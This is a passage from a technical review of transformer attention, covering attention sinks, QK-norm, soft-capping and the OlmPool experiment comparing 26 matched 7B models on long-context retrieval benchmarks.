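These views conflict less than they seem to. Removing the sink from a finished softmax model does damage because the model has no other way to switch its heads off, whereas a model trained with a gate or a sink logit has another way from the start. The sink is useful because it lets a head switch off, and attending to the first token is only one way to do that. Gu and colleagues' runs with values of different lengths support this most directly. The evidence that gates serve the same purpose is weaker, because it rests mainly on which gates make sinks disappear.

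Some sinks may do more than switch heads off. Wang explains that *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* also describes sinks that broadcast information to the rest of the text, and that a gate would not replace these. gpt-oss-20b may have similar sinks. Six of its full-attention layers still put 9% to 17% of their attention weight on the first token even though they have sink logits, and the value vectors they read there are 1.1 to 2.9 times the usual length.

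## QK-norm and soft-capping: a changed mechanism or a changed entropy?

Attention heads assign large logits to the first token when they use it as an attention sink, and to a fact when they retrieve it. QK-norm and soft-capping limit these logits to keep training stable, but QK-norm can also make a model's attention much flatter.

QK-norm and soft-capping might only flatten attention. Heads would then match the same tokens and copy the same content, but with higher entropy in each row. If so, multiplying all the logits by a constant, which changes the softmax's temperature, should restore most of the other model's behaviour, and knockouts should show that both models use the same kinds of heads.

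Alternatively, QK-norm might remove a signal that the ordinary model relies on. In that case, no constant would restore the signal, and scrambling it should damage the ordinary model but barely affect the one with QK-norm.

### Query length, key length and angle

A logit depends on the lengths of the query and the key and on the angle between them:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\lVert q_i \rVert\,\lVert k_j \rVert}{\sqrt{d_k}}\cos\theta_{ij}$$

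The query's length multiplies every logit in its row, so it acts as a temperature for that one token. The key's length affects how strongly its token attracts every later query that points roughly its way. (If the cosine is negative, a longer key repels the query instead.)

Suppose a query's length divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is 5, and the query is compared with three keys. The last two columns show how the weights change if the query doubles in length or if every key has length 1.

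| Key | Cosine | Key length | Logit | Weight | Weight, longer query | Weight, equal keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 12% | 2% | 72% |
| B | 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 88% | 98% | 26% |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4% | under 0.1% | 2% |

Doubling the query's length sharpens the attention row, but B still scores higher than A. Equalising the keys' lengths makes A score higher, because A's direction matches the query better. A temperature never changes the ranking of the keys, so it can't reverse this switch.

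Headwise QK-norm with equal gains removes both kinds of length. In Qwen2.5-7B, which doesn't use QK-norm, *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (2026) measured key lengths from 0.37 to 923, with a mean of 40. Those figures pool all layers and heads, so they don't show how much lengths vary between tokens within one head, which is the variation that could carry a signal.

A model with QK-norm can still store the same information in directions. If all of a head's queries share a component, keys that point further along it will attract more attention from all of them. A query can also spread its attention more evenly by putting part of its fixed length into a direction that no key uses. If a query of length 1 has a component of 0.8 in that direction, only a component of length 0.6 is left for matching, and all its logits shrink by 40%. Both methods use up dimensions the head could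 otherwise use to match content.

### Shuffling the lengths

Tao and colleagues tested whether trained models use key lengths. They ran their matched 190-million-parameter models, each trained on about 2 billion tokens, on 128 passages of web text. In every layer, they gave each key the length of a key at the same position in another passage, without changing its direction.

This intervention is well designed because it keeps the same set of lengths and should hardly change the typical size of the logits. It also leaves lengths that depend on position, such as an unusually short key at the first token, roughly where they were. Any damage must therefore come mainly from giving particular tokens the wrong lengths.

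They shuffled either the length of a token's keys across all 12 heads taken together or the length within each head separately. The table shows the increase in loss, in nats.

| What they shuffled | Ordinary, whole layer | QK-norm, whole layer | Ordinary, each head | QK-norm, each head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query lengths | 0.017 | 0.00001 | 0.176 | 0.102 |
| Key lengths | 0.188 | 0.00012 | 0.769 | 0.628 |
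| Both | 0.225 | 0.00013 | 1.150 | 0.776 |

The ordinary model relies on which token has which key length. An increase of 0.188 nats in loss raises perplexity by about 21%, and a general change in entropy can't explain that increase.

The QK-norm model's 0.00012 is a less clear result because the design nearly guarantees it. These models use layerwise QK-norm, which already makes the whole-layer lengths almost equal, so shuffling them changes very little.

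The per-head results are more informative, because under layerwise QK-norm a head's share of the total can still vary from token to token. Shuffling each head's key lengths raised the QK-norm model's loss by 0.628 nats, not much less than the 0.769 nats for the ordinary model. So the QK-norm model still uses key length, in the form of each head's share of a fixed total. Headwise QK-norm would remove most of that variation too, but the models in this test don't use it.

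In the ordinary model, the lengths of key vectors also matter about 11 times as much as those of query vectors for whole layers, and about 4 times as much for single heads. The model therefore relies mainly on how strongly particular tokens attract attention in general, and less on a separate temperature for each query. This fits poorly with the entropy account, because a token's general attraction affects which token a head prefers.

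Losing this signal doesn't seem to make larger models worse at predicting text. At 190 million parameters, validation loss was 4.19 without QK-norm and 4.10 with it. At a billion it was 3.09 for both, and at 7 billion it was 2.89 without and 2.90 with. Tao and colleagues ran the shuffling test only on the smallest models, so it's unclear whether the larger ones rely on length to the same extent.

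### Training with one length or neither

A finished model can depend on key lengths even if a new model could learn to do without them. In *QUEST*, Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026) provide a useful comparison by also training models in which only the queries or only the keys are normalised. They call the keys-only version QUEST. These are the results for language models with 90 million parameters, trained and tested on Wikipedia text.

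| What the model normalises | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| Neither | 28.85 |
| Queries only | 28.69 |
| Queries and keys | 28.62 |
| Keys only | 28.48 |

The model without key lengths did best, although Tao and colleagues found that their ordinary model relied most on key lengths. The models differ by at most 0.013 nats, so the order could easily be chance. Normalising both queries and keys worked best in Tao and colleagues' own 190-million-parameter runs, where perplexity on Wikipedia text was 122.8 with neither normalised, 116.1 with only the keys normalised and 111.8 with both. In both studies, a model trained without key lengths did no worse than one trained with them. Presumably it learns to carry any information it needs in some other form, much as Li's models learned induction without RoPE's directional signal.

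Govindarajan and colleagues also built a toy task on which QK-norm failed almost completely. A one-layer model with one head receives a list of vectors and has to report the label attached to the one that comes from an unusual distribution. In about half the training examples, the unusual vector is close to a fixed telltale vector, which the head can learn to look for instead.

With unnormalised keys, failed runs typically relied on the telltale, whose key grew longer during training, and the head never learned to find the answer in other examples. QUEST reached the correct solution in 58% of runs across a range of learning rates and weight decays, compared with about 0% for the QK-norm variants.

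The proposed explanation for the QK-norm failures is that normalisation discarded the vector's length, which carried the answer. This can't be the full explanation, because QUEST discards key lengths too. The query in this model comes from a fixed classification token, so it is the same for every input, and its length is in effect one learned number. One of the QK-norm variants has a learned scale for each head, so it should be able to produce any attention row that QUEST can. The failure looks like a problem with learning the solution rather than representing it.

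*QK-Normed MLA* compares QK-norm with clipping, which shrinks the query and key weights whenever the largest logit passes a threshold. Clipping limits the logits but still lets query and key lengths vary from token to token. In models with 400 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, QK-norm had lower loss throughout training. This suggests that token-specific lengths are not very valuable for ordinary prediction.

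By contrast, Tao and colleagues propose QK-MAP, an alternative to QK-norm that passes each token's vector through learned sines and cosines before forming queries and keys. It had the lowest loss at all five model sizes, including a validation loss of 2.86 at 7 billion parameters, and they attribute this to its keeping information about magnitude. However, the vector entering their attention layer has already been through an RMSNorm, which removes most differences in magnitude. The improvement may come from the sines and cosines making queries and keys a nonlinear function of the input.

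### Length as interference

Some of the variation in length may be noise. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, point out that most transformers divide each token's whole vector by its length before it enters attention. If one part of the vector is large, such as the part encoding the type of word, the division shrinks the part that encodes position. A head that reads only position then produces a shorter key for a reason unrelated to position.

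They prove that slightly rescaling a query can't change which token a sharply focused head selects, but that rescaling keys can. If the selected key points exactly along the query and another key is 17 degrees away, the head switches to the second key once it is about 5% longer than the first. They call this switch "circuit collapse". In an induction circuit, it would happen if the previous-token head suddenly attended to a different token.

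One experiment tested how fragile a real model is by adding random noise to the lengths of queries, keys and values in a small transformer trained on addition. It took 11% noise to switch 1% of the sharply focused attention rows to another token, and 7.5% and 5.5% in two other versions of the model. Noise of 1% in all layers lowered accuracy by at least 10%, but most of the damage came through heads with more diffuse attention. Because the noise was artificial, these results measure the model's sensitivity to interference, not how much interference normally occurs.

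Menary and colleagues then trained a model that normalises the queries, keys and values instead of the vector entering attention. This change should prevent the interference, so one might expect the model to generalise better.

| Test problems | Normalised input | Normalised queries, keys and values |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| New, intermediate complexity | 87.5% | 82.5% |
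| New, greater complexity | 66.7% | 46.8% |

It generalised considerably worse. The two models must have learned somewhat different solutions, even though they did about equally well on familiar problems. The residual stream differed as well. With normalised input, 90% of the vectors that heads attended to had lengths within 20% of the typical value, while the other model's lengths varied much more widely. (In one further version of the experiment, the two were closer.)

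This suggests that the mechanism changed, but the evidence isn't specific to QK-norm, because the second model also normalises its values and drops the usual normalisation of the input. Flatter attention might also do more harm on more complex problems, so a change in entropy could explain part of the gap.

### Finding a fact in a long text

In *Rope to Nope and Back Again*, Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025) report the largest difference in attention patterns. They trained three 8-billion-parameter models on 750 billion tokens: one with ordinary RoPE attention, one with RoPE and headwise QK-norm, and one with NoPE. They then fine-tuned all three on a mix of 8,192-token and 65,536-token texts.

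| Model | Validation loss | MMLU | Retrieval at 65,536 tokens (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 1.52 | 48.6% | 9.82 |
| RoPE with QK-norm | 1.53 | 48.2% | 7.93 |
| NoPE | 1.58 | 47.6% | 9.03 |

QK-norm made almost no difference on ordinary tests but clearly hurt retrieval, which required finding one sentence hidden in a long document. Bertsch and colleagues, who later tested this problem in OlmPool, credit this study with the first observation of it.

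Yang and colleagues then measured how attention from the question and answer at the end of the document was distributed, averaging over all heads and layers.

| Document length | Model | First 10 tokens | Hidden sentence | Other text | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | RoPE | 38.6% | 3.3% | 38.1% | 20.0% |
| 8,000 | QK-norm | 2.4% | 1.7% | 80.2% | 15.7% |
| 8,000 | NoPE | 30.6% | 4.5% | 45.0% | 19.9% |
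| 32,000 | RoPE | 35.4% | 2.0% | 43.4% | 19.2% |
| 32,000 | QK-norm | 0.6% | 0.6% | 85.2% | 13.6% |
| 32,000 | NoPE | 28.1% | 3.3% | 49.8% | 18.9% |
| 128,000 | RoPE | 34.6% | 0.10% | 47.5% | 17.8% |
| 128,000 | QK-norm | 0.1% | 0.04% | 89.9% | 9.9% |
| 128,000 | NoPE | 8.5% | 0.73% | 81.6% | 9.3% |

With QK-norm, the attention sink almost disappears and most of the weight spreads over irrelevant text. At 8,000 tokens, the entropy of the combined attention was 6.0 for RoPE and 10.7 for QK-norm. At 128,000 tokens, it was 7.6 for RoPE and 14.1 for QK-norm. If these values are in bits, as their size implies, the entropy at 128,000 tokens is equivalent to an even spread over about 200 tokens for RoPE and about 18,000 for QK-norm. But combining heads can make attention look flatter than it is in any single head, since several sharp heads may focus on different places.

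Yang and colleagues attribute the result to the loss of magnitude information, which brings the logits closer together. They didn't test this explanation with an intervention, but the data support a few narrower conclusions.

Losing the attention sink can't explain the weaker attention to the hidden sentence. At 32,000 tokens, that sentence's share of attention fell from 2.0% to 0.6%, but the heads that had attended mostly to the first token gave the sentence little attention to begin with. Either fewer heads now attend to the sentence, or those that do attend to it less strongly.

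A uniformly higher temperature doesn't fully fit the results either. It should flatten every preference, including any preference for recent text, but Yang and colleagues found a stronger preference for recent text with QK-norm after excluding the first ten tokens and the last 3% of the document. If the model needed only a constant multiplier on its logits, training could have supplied it by raising the gains, because the ceiling on sharpness needs only a modest increase. The gains may have changed too slowly during training, though, and nobody has reported multiplying this model's logits by a constant and repeating the retrieval test.

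Heads that lost their sink may still switch off by spreading their attention over so much text that their output is nearly constant. In that case, the attention pattern changed a great deal while the function stayed much the same. Measuring how much these heads' outputs vary from token to token would help to test this.

Tao and colleagues found milder effects in their 7-billion-parameter models. They inserted evidence into 32 to 600 tokens of distracting text and measured how strongly attention from the end of the question favoured the evidence.

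| Prompt | Ordinary | QK-norm |
|---|---|---|
| One piece of evidence | 0.272 | 0.238 |
| Two pieces | 0.352 | 0.318 |
| Three pieces | 0.418 | 0.415 |
| Mixed tasks | 0.342 | 0.290 |

QK-norm lowered the contrast in all four cases, though barely in the third, but it didn't remove the sink. In texts of 512 tokens, the first token received 3.9% of attention in the ordinary model and 4.2% with QK-norm, compared with 1.3% if every row were uniform. Layerwise QK-norm may explain the difference from Yang and colleagues' result, since it lets a head keep a large share of the total vector length. The difference could also arise because these models were trained on only 20 billion tokens and the texts were far shorter.

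### Attention to the fact is a poor guide to retrieval

In Yang and colleagues' other comparisons, attention to the hidden sentence was only loosely related to success. The NoPE model put more attention on that sentence than the RoPE model did at all three lengths, yet the RoPE model scored higher at 65,536 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, the RoPE model put only 0.1% of its attention on the sentence and still scored 7.4.

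They also trained a hybrid that alternates RoPE and NoPE layers, without QK-norm. At 32,000 tokens, its NoPE layers put 7.7% of their attention on the hidden sentence, compared with 0.04% for its RoPE layers. Raising RoPE's base from 10,000 to 4 million during fine-tuning lowered both the NoPE layers' share, to 3.7%, and the retrieval score at 128,000 tokens, from 8.0 to 6.2.

Then they limited the RoPE layers to a window of 8,192 tokens. The score rose from 8.0 to 9.6, although the NoPE layers' attention to the sentence fell slightly, to 7.4%. The improvement must have come from something this average doesn't capture. Yang and colleagues suggest that distant text had been adding noise to the RoPE layers' outputs, which the NoPE layers then searched.

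Their final design used three windowed RoPE layers for every full NoPE layer and left out QK-norm. After training on 5 trillion tokens, it scored 74.8 on a set of retrieval tasks at 256,000 tokens, compared with 57.1 for a model with RoPE throughout. The two models differ in both windowing and position encoding, so the comparison does not show the effect of QK-norm.

### What the stability experiments add

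Developers rarely look inside the model when they run stability experiments. The OLMo 2 team added QK-norm and moved the normalisation at the same time. According to their report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), neither change gave good results alone, but together they reduced gradient growth and gradient spikes. If so, it makes little sense to credit each change with a separate share of the benefit.

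The open model Marin 32B gained QK-norm partway through training. According to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the model began with a design like Llama 3's, and persistent loss spikes appeared after about 70,000 steps. Marin's training log describes several fixes that made little difference, such as limiting gradients more tightly and skipping unusual batches. The team then switched to the design of Qwen3 32B, which includes QK-norm, and Marin's retrospective reports that this resolved the instability.

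The episode shows that a large model can survive losing its query and key lengths after tens of thousands of steps. Heads that relied on length had to adapt or be replaced, so researchers could study how mechanisms changed by tracing the same induction and retrieval heads in checkpoints from before and after the switch. But the training team had no reason to continue a second copy without QK-norm, so any change the researchers found might also come from further training.

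A stable comparison model that keeps the lengths of its query and key vectors would help separate the two effects of QK-norm. Anson and Aitchison (2025) show one way to train such a model in *Controlling changes to attention logits*. In models of about a billion parameters, they lowered the learning rates of the query and key weights as those weights grew, and training was about as stable as with QK-norm. The comparison would also need a control for the different learning rates, since they can change how sharp attention becomes.

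### Soft-capping keeps the lengths

Soft-capping acts on the logit after the dot product. With a cap of $c$, the capped logit has the slope

$$\frac{d}{ds}\left[c\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{s}{c}\right)\right] = 1 - \tanh^2\!\left(\frac{s}{c}\right)$$

The slope determines how much of the difference between two nearby logits remains after capping. By the chain rule, it also scales the gradient that reaches the queries and keys. Each cell in this table gives the capped logit, followed by the slope.

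| Raw logit | Cap of 50 | Cap of 30 | Cap of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9, slope 0.96 | 9.6, slope 0.90 | 6.8, slope 0.28 |
| 50 | 38.1, slope 0.42 | 27.9, slope 0.13 | 8.0, slope 0.00001 |
| 100 | 48.2, slope 0.07 | 29.9, slope 0.005 | 8.0, slope near 0 |

With soft-capping, keys with larger norms still receive more attention, and queries with larger norms still produce sharper attention rows. So there is less reason to expect a changed mechanism than with QK-norm, except perhaps in a head that depends on the difference between two very large logits.

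The best controlled evidence on soft-capping concerns training stability. *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) studies runs in which low-precision arithmetic makes attention collapse. When the logits passed a warning threshold, the experimenters switched on a cap of 30 or 8. Both caps rescued the runs, and their final losses were 0.004 to 0.018 lower than those of reference runs with QK-norm.

They then kept the capped logits but removed the cap's slope from the gradient, so that the queries and keys were updated as if there were no cap. In the seeds they tried, the cap no longer rescued training. Limiting the logits, and with them the sharpness of attention, was therefore not enough. The cap had worked because it weakened the updates to queries and keys whose logits were already large.

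*Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) combines the two designs by normalising queries and keys, then capping their dot product. Its authors expected them to complement each other, since QK-norm controls the vectors and the cap controls the softmax's input.

Google's *Gemma explained* credits Gemma 3's switch from soft-capping to QK-norm with better accuracy and faster processing. Gemma 3 also arranges its windowed layers differently, so comparing the released models can't confirm the claim about accuracy. None of this work on soft-capping traces a circuit or knocks out heads in models trained with and without a cap, so whether soft-capping changes any learned mechanism is still untested.

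## Twenty-six matched 7B models: the OlmPool experiment

Yang and colleagues found that QK-norm hurts retrieval from long texts, but they tested it in only one design. A feature that does little harm in one model may be much more harmful in another whose attention is already restricted in other ways. OlmPool, a set of 26 models trained by Bertsch and colleagues, makes it possible to check this because it varies QK-norm alongside three other features.

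The set gives good evidence that these features affect how well a model handles long texts. It gives much weaker evidence about mechanisms, because Bertsch and colleagues measured attention patterns in all 26 models but didn't intervene on any heads.

### Four features, one recipe

The models have between 7.0 and 8.1 billion parameters and differ in four main ways:

- **QK-norm.** A model has none, the layerwise version or the headwise version. Bertsch and colleagues also varied whether the model normalises the input of each sub-layer (prenorm) or its output (post-norm).
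- **Shared keys and values.** Each of the 32 query heads has its own key-value head, or they share 16, 8 or 4.
- **Windows.** Three of every four layers have a 4,096-token window, or every layer has full attention.
- **Length of the pretraining texts.** These are 4,096 tokens (4K) or 8,192 tokens (8K).

Training had two stages. Each model first saw 140 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining data. Bertsch and colleagues then carried out a context extension, which adapts a finished model to longer texts. They raised RoPE's base, which slows the rotations, and trained on another 10 billion tokens in texts of about 64,000 tokens (64K) while lowering the learning rate to zero. The whole project took about 170,000 hours of GPU time. (Ai2's *OlmPool* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI's announcement, puts this at 160,000 hours and in one place mentions a run of 1 trillion tokens, which doesn't match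 the paper.)

All the models used Olmo 3's learning rate and batch size, which is a possible weakness because the best learning rate can differ between designs. But a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the QK-norm models' lower scores, because Olmo 3 has QK-norm and its settings should suit models with QK-norm at least as well as models without it.

The models also differ in two smaller ways. The optimiser skips any update with an unusually large gradient, so a few batches updated some models but not others. The model built to match Qwen3 has 36 layers instead of 32.

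### Similar on short texts, far apart on long ones

The main test is HELMET, a set of long-text tasks that includes retrieval, question answering, reranking search results and learning from examples in the prompt. Bertsch and colleagues left out the tasks that need another language model to judge the answers. With texts of about 32,000 tokens (32K), scores ranged from 29.9 to 56.4, so the worst model scored 47% below the best.

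Almost none of the measures that developers normally monitor would have predicted this. The table shows how much of the variation in HELMET scores at 32K each measure explains on its own ($R^2$, where 1 is a perfect straight-line fit).

| Measure | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Loss at the end of pretraining | 0.29 |
| Loss at the end of context extension | 0.06 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text, before extension | 0.39 |
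| Average of 16 short benchmarks, before extension | 0.17 |
| HELMET at 8K, before extension | 0.32 |

Even the 0.39 overstates the relationship, since it is the best result from 11 samples of text. Perplexity on academic papers and code explained between 1% and 20% of the variation.

A likely reason is that nearby text is enough to predict most tokens, so a model can be much worse at using distant text and still predict almost as well on average.

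### Pairs that differ in one feature

The published scores include several minimal pairs. The models in each row below differ only in the named feature and started from the same weights wherever the shapes allowed. Scores are for HELMET at 32K.

| Feature added | What both models have | Without | With | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layerwise QK-norm | Prenorm, windows, 32 key-value heads | 53.7 | 46.3 | −7.4 |
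| Layerwise QK-norm | Prenorm, full attention, 8 key-value heads | 52.4 | 51.4 | −1.0 |
| Windows | QK-norm, 32 key-value heads, 8K texts | 48.7 | 47.5 | −1.2 |
| Windows | QK-norm, 32 key-value heads, 4K texts | 42.9 | 35.0 | −7.9 |
| Windows | No QK-norm, 8 key-value heads | 52.4 | 44.8 | −7.6 |
| 4K texts instead of 8K | QK-norm, full attention, 32 key-value heads | 48.7 | 47.4 | −1.3 |
| 4K texts instead of 8K | No QK-norm, full attention, 8 key-value heads | 52.4 | 50.2 | −2.2 |
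| 4 key-value heads instead of 8 | No QK-norm, full attention | 52.4 | 49.1 | −3.3 |

Every change lowers the score, but the same feature can cost one point in one design and seven or more in another.

At 32K, QK-norm seems to matter only in the windowed model, but the pattern differs at other text lengths. This table shows how adding QK-norm to the same two designs changes their HELMET scores.

| Length of test texts | Windows, 32 key-value heads | Full attention, 8 key-value heads |
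|---|---|---|
| 8K | −2.4 | +1.6 |
| 16K | −5.9 | +1.0 |
| 32K | −7.4 | −1.0 |
| 64K | −8.7 | −6.0 |

The drop in score with QK-norm grows with length in both designs, and by 64K it is almost as large in the full-attention model as in the windowed one. RULER, a set of artificial retrieval tasks, shows similar drops at 64K, of 7.8 and 5.3 points. So QK-norm probably harms both designs, starting at shorter lengths in the windowed one.

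This is consistent with a head needing a larger logit lead in a longer text. But it isn't strong support for that explanation, because the required lead grows slowly and layerwise QK-norm lets a head somewhat exceed its usual ceiling.

### The combination that would not train

In OlmPool, QK-norm is partly confounded with the placement of the other normalisation. All eight models without QK-norm use prenorm, because runs with post-norm and no QK-norm diverged. Of the 18 models with QK-norm, 15 use post-norm.

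This affects the result that Bertsch and colleagues emphasise most, which comes from two comparisons that each change two things at once. Removing QK-norm from the Olmo 3 design and switching it to prenorm raised the score by about 6 points. Making the reverse changes to the Llama 3 design lowered its score by about 4.

The clean prenorm pairs suggest that QK-norm accounts for most of the difference. With QK-norm, switching from prenorm to post-norm raises the score by 1.2 points in the windowed design and lowers it by 2.9 in the full-attention design, so norm placement has no consistent effect. But the set can't show what QK-norm does under post-norm.

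Bertsch and colleagues also report that headwise QK-norm is slightly worse than layerwise. In their one clean pair, headwise QK-norm scores 0.6 points lower on HELMET at 32K, but 2.3 points higher at 64K and 3.3 points higher on RULER at 32K, so this pair doesn't support ranking either above the other.

One combination may have a larger effect. The worst model in the set, at 29.9, has headwise QK-norm, windows and 8 key-value heads. A model with layerwise QK-norm and different starting weights, but otherwise the same design, scored 42.7. Only one model has the headwise combination, so it is hard to know how much of the 12.8-point gap would remain in a second run.

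### How much could be chance

OlmPool contains four pairs of models that differ only in their starting weights. Their HELMET scores at 32K differ by 1.2, 3.6, 3.9 and 4.5 points.

Five of the eight changes in the table of minimal pairs are smaller than 4.5 points. At this length, chance could explain the effects of shorter pretraining texts, of going from 8 to 4 key-value heads, of windows in the 8K model with QK-norm, and of QK-norm in the full-attention model.

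Bertsch and colleagues say they discuss only effects that are, on average, substantially larger than the mean effect of starting weights. They put that mean at 7.7% of the range across all their long-text measures, which would be about 2 points on HELMET at 32K. But the four pairs differ by an average of 3.3 points on that test. Their standard is therefore too lenient for the scores they report most often.

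Another comparison suggests that sharing starting weights, as the two models in a minimal pair do, doesn't reduce noise much. Bertsch and colleagues trained two designs both with and without 8-bit arithmetic in some layers, keeping the starting weights the same. The lower precision raised one design's score from 38.8 to 42.7 and lowered the other's from 47.5 to 46.7. They conclude that the lower precision has no consistent effect and may act purely as noise. If so, noise can move a score by almost 4 points even when two runs start from the same weights.

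The 7.4-point drop from QK-norm is better supported. Five models have windows, 32 key-value heads, 8K texts and some form of QK-norm, and they score between 42.8 and 47.5. The only model with the same three settings but no QK-norm scores 53.7. The low scores are clearly not due to chance, but the high score comes from a single run.

The effect of the number of key-value heads is harder to assess, because those runs can't fully share starting weights. In the Llama 3 design, the scores with 4, 8, 16 and 32 key-value heads are 49.1, 52.4, 56.4 and 54.4. The model with 16 is also the largest, at 8.1 billion parameters. More key-value heads probably help, but these four runs can't show that 16 are better than 32.

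### Windows cost more than one point

Bertsch and colleagues estimate that windows lower performance by about 1 point in a model without shared keys, but the size of the drop depends on the test. For the same pair of models, the RULER score at 32K falls from 59.3 to 54.1.

LongPPL, which measures perplexity only on tokens that a model needs distant text to predict, shows an even clearer effect. In that pair it rises from 3.70 to 4.38 (lower is better). Across the set, the 11 models with full attention score between 3.41 and 3.85, and the 15 with windows score between 4.23 and 5.21. The two groups don't overlap, even though the models also differ in other features.

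The three measures correlate closely overall, as Bertsch and colleagues note, but that correlation hides this difference. The windowed model that scores 53.7 on HELMET has a worse LongPPL than a full-attention model that scores 42.9. Windowed attention evidently makes a model worse at some uses of distant text that HELMET barely tests.

The pair pretrained on 4K texts is an exception to the one-point figure even on HELMET, where the loss is 7.9 points. The 4,096-token window covered each whole text during pretraining, so the two models should have learned the same weights, apart from rounding and skipped updates. The window first made a difference during the context extension, when texts became 16 times as long. Most of the 7.9 points must therefore come from the extension and the test, or from chance, rather than from what the model learned in pretraining.

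### Windows and shared keys together

Combining windows with shared keys and values has the largest and best-replicated effect. Bertsch and colleagues report that adding windows to models with shared keys lowers scores by about 9 points on average. The table gives HELMET scores at 32K for models pretrained on 8K texts, leaving out runs with 8-bit arithmetic or headwise QK-norm. Where a cell has two scores, they come from runs with different starting weights.

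| Design | 32 key-value heads | 8 key-value heads |
|---|---|---|
| No QK-norm, full attention | 54.4 | 52.4 |
| No QK-norm, windows | 53.7 | 44.8 and 43.6 |
| QK-norm and post-norm, full attention | 48.7 | 48.5 |
| QK-norm and post-norm, windows | 47.5 | 38.8 and 35.2 |

Without QK-norm, windows alone lower the score by 0.7 and shared keys alone lower it by 2.0. If the two drops added up, a model with both would score 51.7. The two models with both average 44.2, 7.5 points lower. With QK-norm, the same calculation gives 47.3, and the two models average 37.0.

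Four low scores out of four are unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the effect is less certain. In the 8-bit runs with layerwise QK-norm and windows, the model with 8 key-value heads scored 42.7, while the two with 32 scored 46.7 and 42.8. Models compared across columns also differ in their starting weights and feed-forward widths.

### Counting the features

Bertsch and colleagues could predict a model's score fairly well just by counting how many of the four features it has: QK-norm, shared keys, windows and 4K pretraining texts. The count explains 67% of the variation in HELMET scores at 32K, or 61% when they predicted each model's score from the other 25.

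| Number of features | Models | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 54.4 | 54.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 52.1 | 48.7 to 56.4 |
| 2 | 13 | 46.6 | 42.8 to 51.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 36.3 | 29.9 to 42.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 38.4 | 36.9 to 39.9 |

They describe the count as a better predictor than a regression with a separate weight for each feature. If both use the same yes-or-no features, the count can't fit the same 26 scores better, because it is a special case of the regression in which all the weights are equal. It could still be better at predicting models left out of the fit, since four weights estimated from so few models would be unreliable.

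The count is a useful rule for developers, but it doesn't show that the features are interchangeable. The set covers 12 of the 16 possible combinations, and every model with three or four features has both QK-norm and windows. For example, no model combines QK-norm, shared keys and 4K texts with full attention. The steep fall between two and three features may therefore come from particular combinations, such as windows with shared keys, rather than from the number of features.

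The two models with all four features score no worse than those with three. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the effects of windows and short pretraining texts overlap, because both keep layers from attending beyond 4,096 tokens in pretraining. That seems right, because only a quarter of the layers in a model with windows can attend further, and shorter texts remove long-range training only from those layers.

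### More training does not close the gap

A design that only slowed down learning would catch up with more training. Bertsch and colleagues checked this in three ways.

The OlmPool researchers first repeated the extension with 1 billion and 50 billion tokens for three designs: the worst one, Olmo 3's and Llama 3's. All three improved with more tokens, but the gaps stayed about the same. After 50 billion tokens, the worst design still scored lower than the Llama 3 design had after 1 billion.

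They also pretrained the worst design and the Olmo 3 design for up to 2 trillion tokens, extending each after 70 billion, 140 billion, 280 billion and 2 trillion. The gap between the two designs was smallest at 70 billion tokens and fairly steady from 140 billion onwards.

They also tried extending the context with YaRN, which rescales RoPE's rotations differently. They trained the Olmo 3 design, the Llama 3 design and the best design on 5 billion tokens of 32K texts and then 5 billion of 64K texts. All three scored lower than with the original method, but their ranking stayed the same.

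These results make it unlikely that a simple delay explains the large gaps. A delay could still explain the small single-feature effects, which Bertsch and colleagues didn't retest. The repeated extensions also start from the same pretrained models, so a lucky or unlucky pretraining run would affect every repeat. This matters for the Llama 3 and Olmo 3 designs, which differ by only 4.9 points on HELMET at 32K. They differ more clearly on other measures, with RULER scores of 64.6 and 54.1 at the same length.

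Llama 3's design also scores higher than Qwen3's (52.4 versus 46.9), which is one reason Bertsch and colleagues credit Llama 3's architecture for how easily the model adapts to long texts.

### Weaker sinks and less attention to the needle

To look for an explanation, Bertsch and colleagues ran all the models on 100 long documents, including books, government reports and legal texts. They measured each head's attention entropy at four positions between 1K and 32K, and how much attention went to the sink, which they defined as the first 100 tokens a layer can see.

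Models without QK-norm had stronger sinks, and stronger sinks correlated with better scores on long texts ($R^2 = 0.38$). Bertsch and colleagues suggest that ordinary attention uses sinks to dispose of unneeded attention weight, and that models without QK-norm learn to do this by default.

The correlation is weak evidence that sinks help. Among models without QK-norm, those with windows have weaker sinks in their full-attention layers. Sink strength therefore varies with two of the features that lower scores, and it predicts scores less well than the feature count does. Weak sinks could be a by-product of these features and not a cause of the lower scores. One test would be to give a model with QK-norm a learned sink logit and see whether its long-text score improves.

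The comparison also mixes the effect of QK-norm with the effect of where normalisation is placed, since most of the QK-norm models use post-norm and none of the others do. The pre-norm pairs would allow a cleaner comparison, but Bertsch and colleagues don't report sink strength for them separately.

Two models could have similar average attention sinks but very different numbers of heads that are almost completely switched off. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) examines a vision-language model built on Olmo 3, which has layerwise QK-norm. The first position received 25% of attention on average, but in a sample of late layers, only 8.5% of the measured attention rows put more than 88% of their weight on it. The figure was 58% in Qwen3-8B, which has headwise QK-norm.

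Bertsch and colleagues then hid a fact, or "needle", in the documents and measured how much attention it received just before the model began to answer. Every model with QK-norm gave the needle less attention than the models without it. But attention to the needle correlated at most slightly with the long-text scores.

An average over all heads may be the wrong measure here too. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads. If ten of them retrieved the needle and each put half its attention on it, they would add only about 0.5 percentage points to the average. Small changes in hundreds of irrelevant heads could hide a change in those ten.

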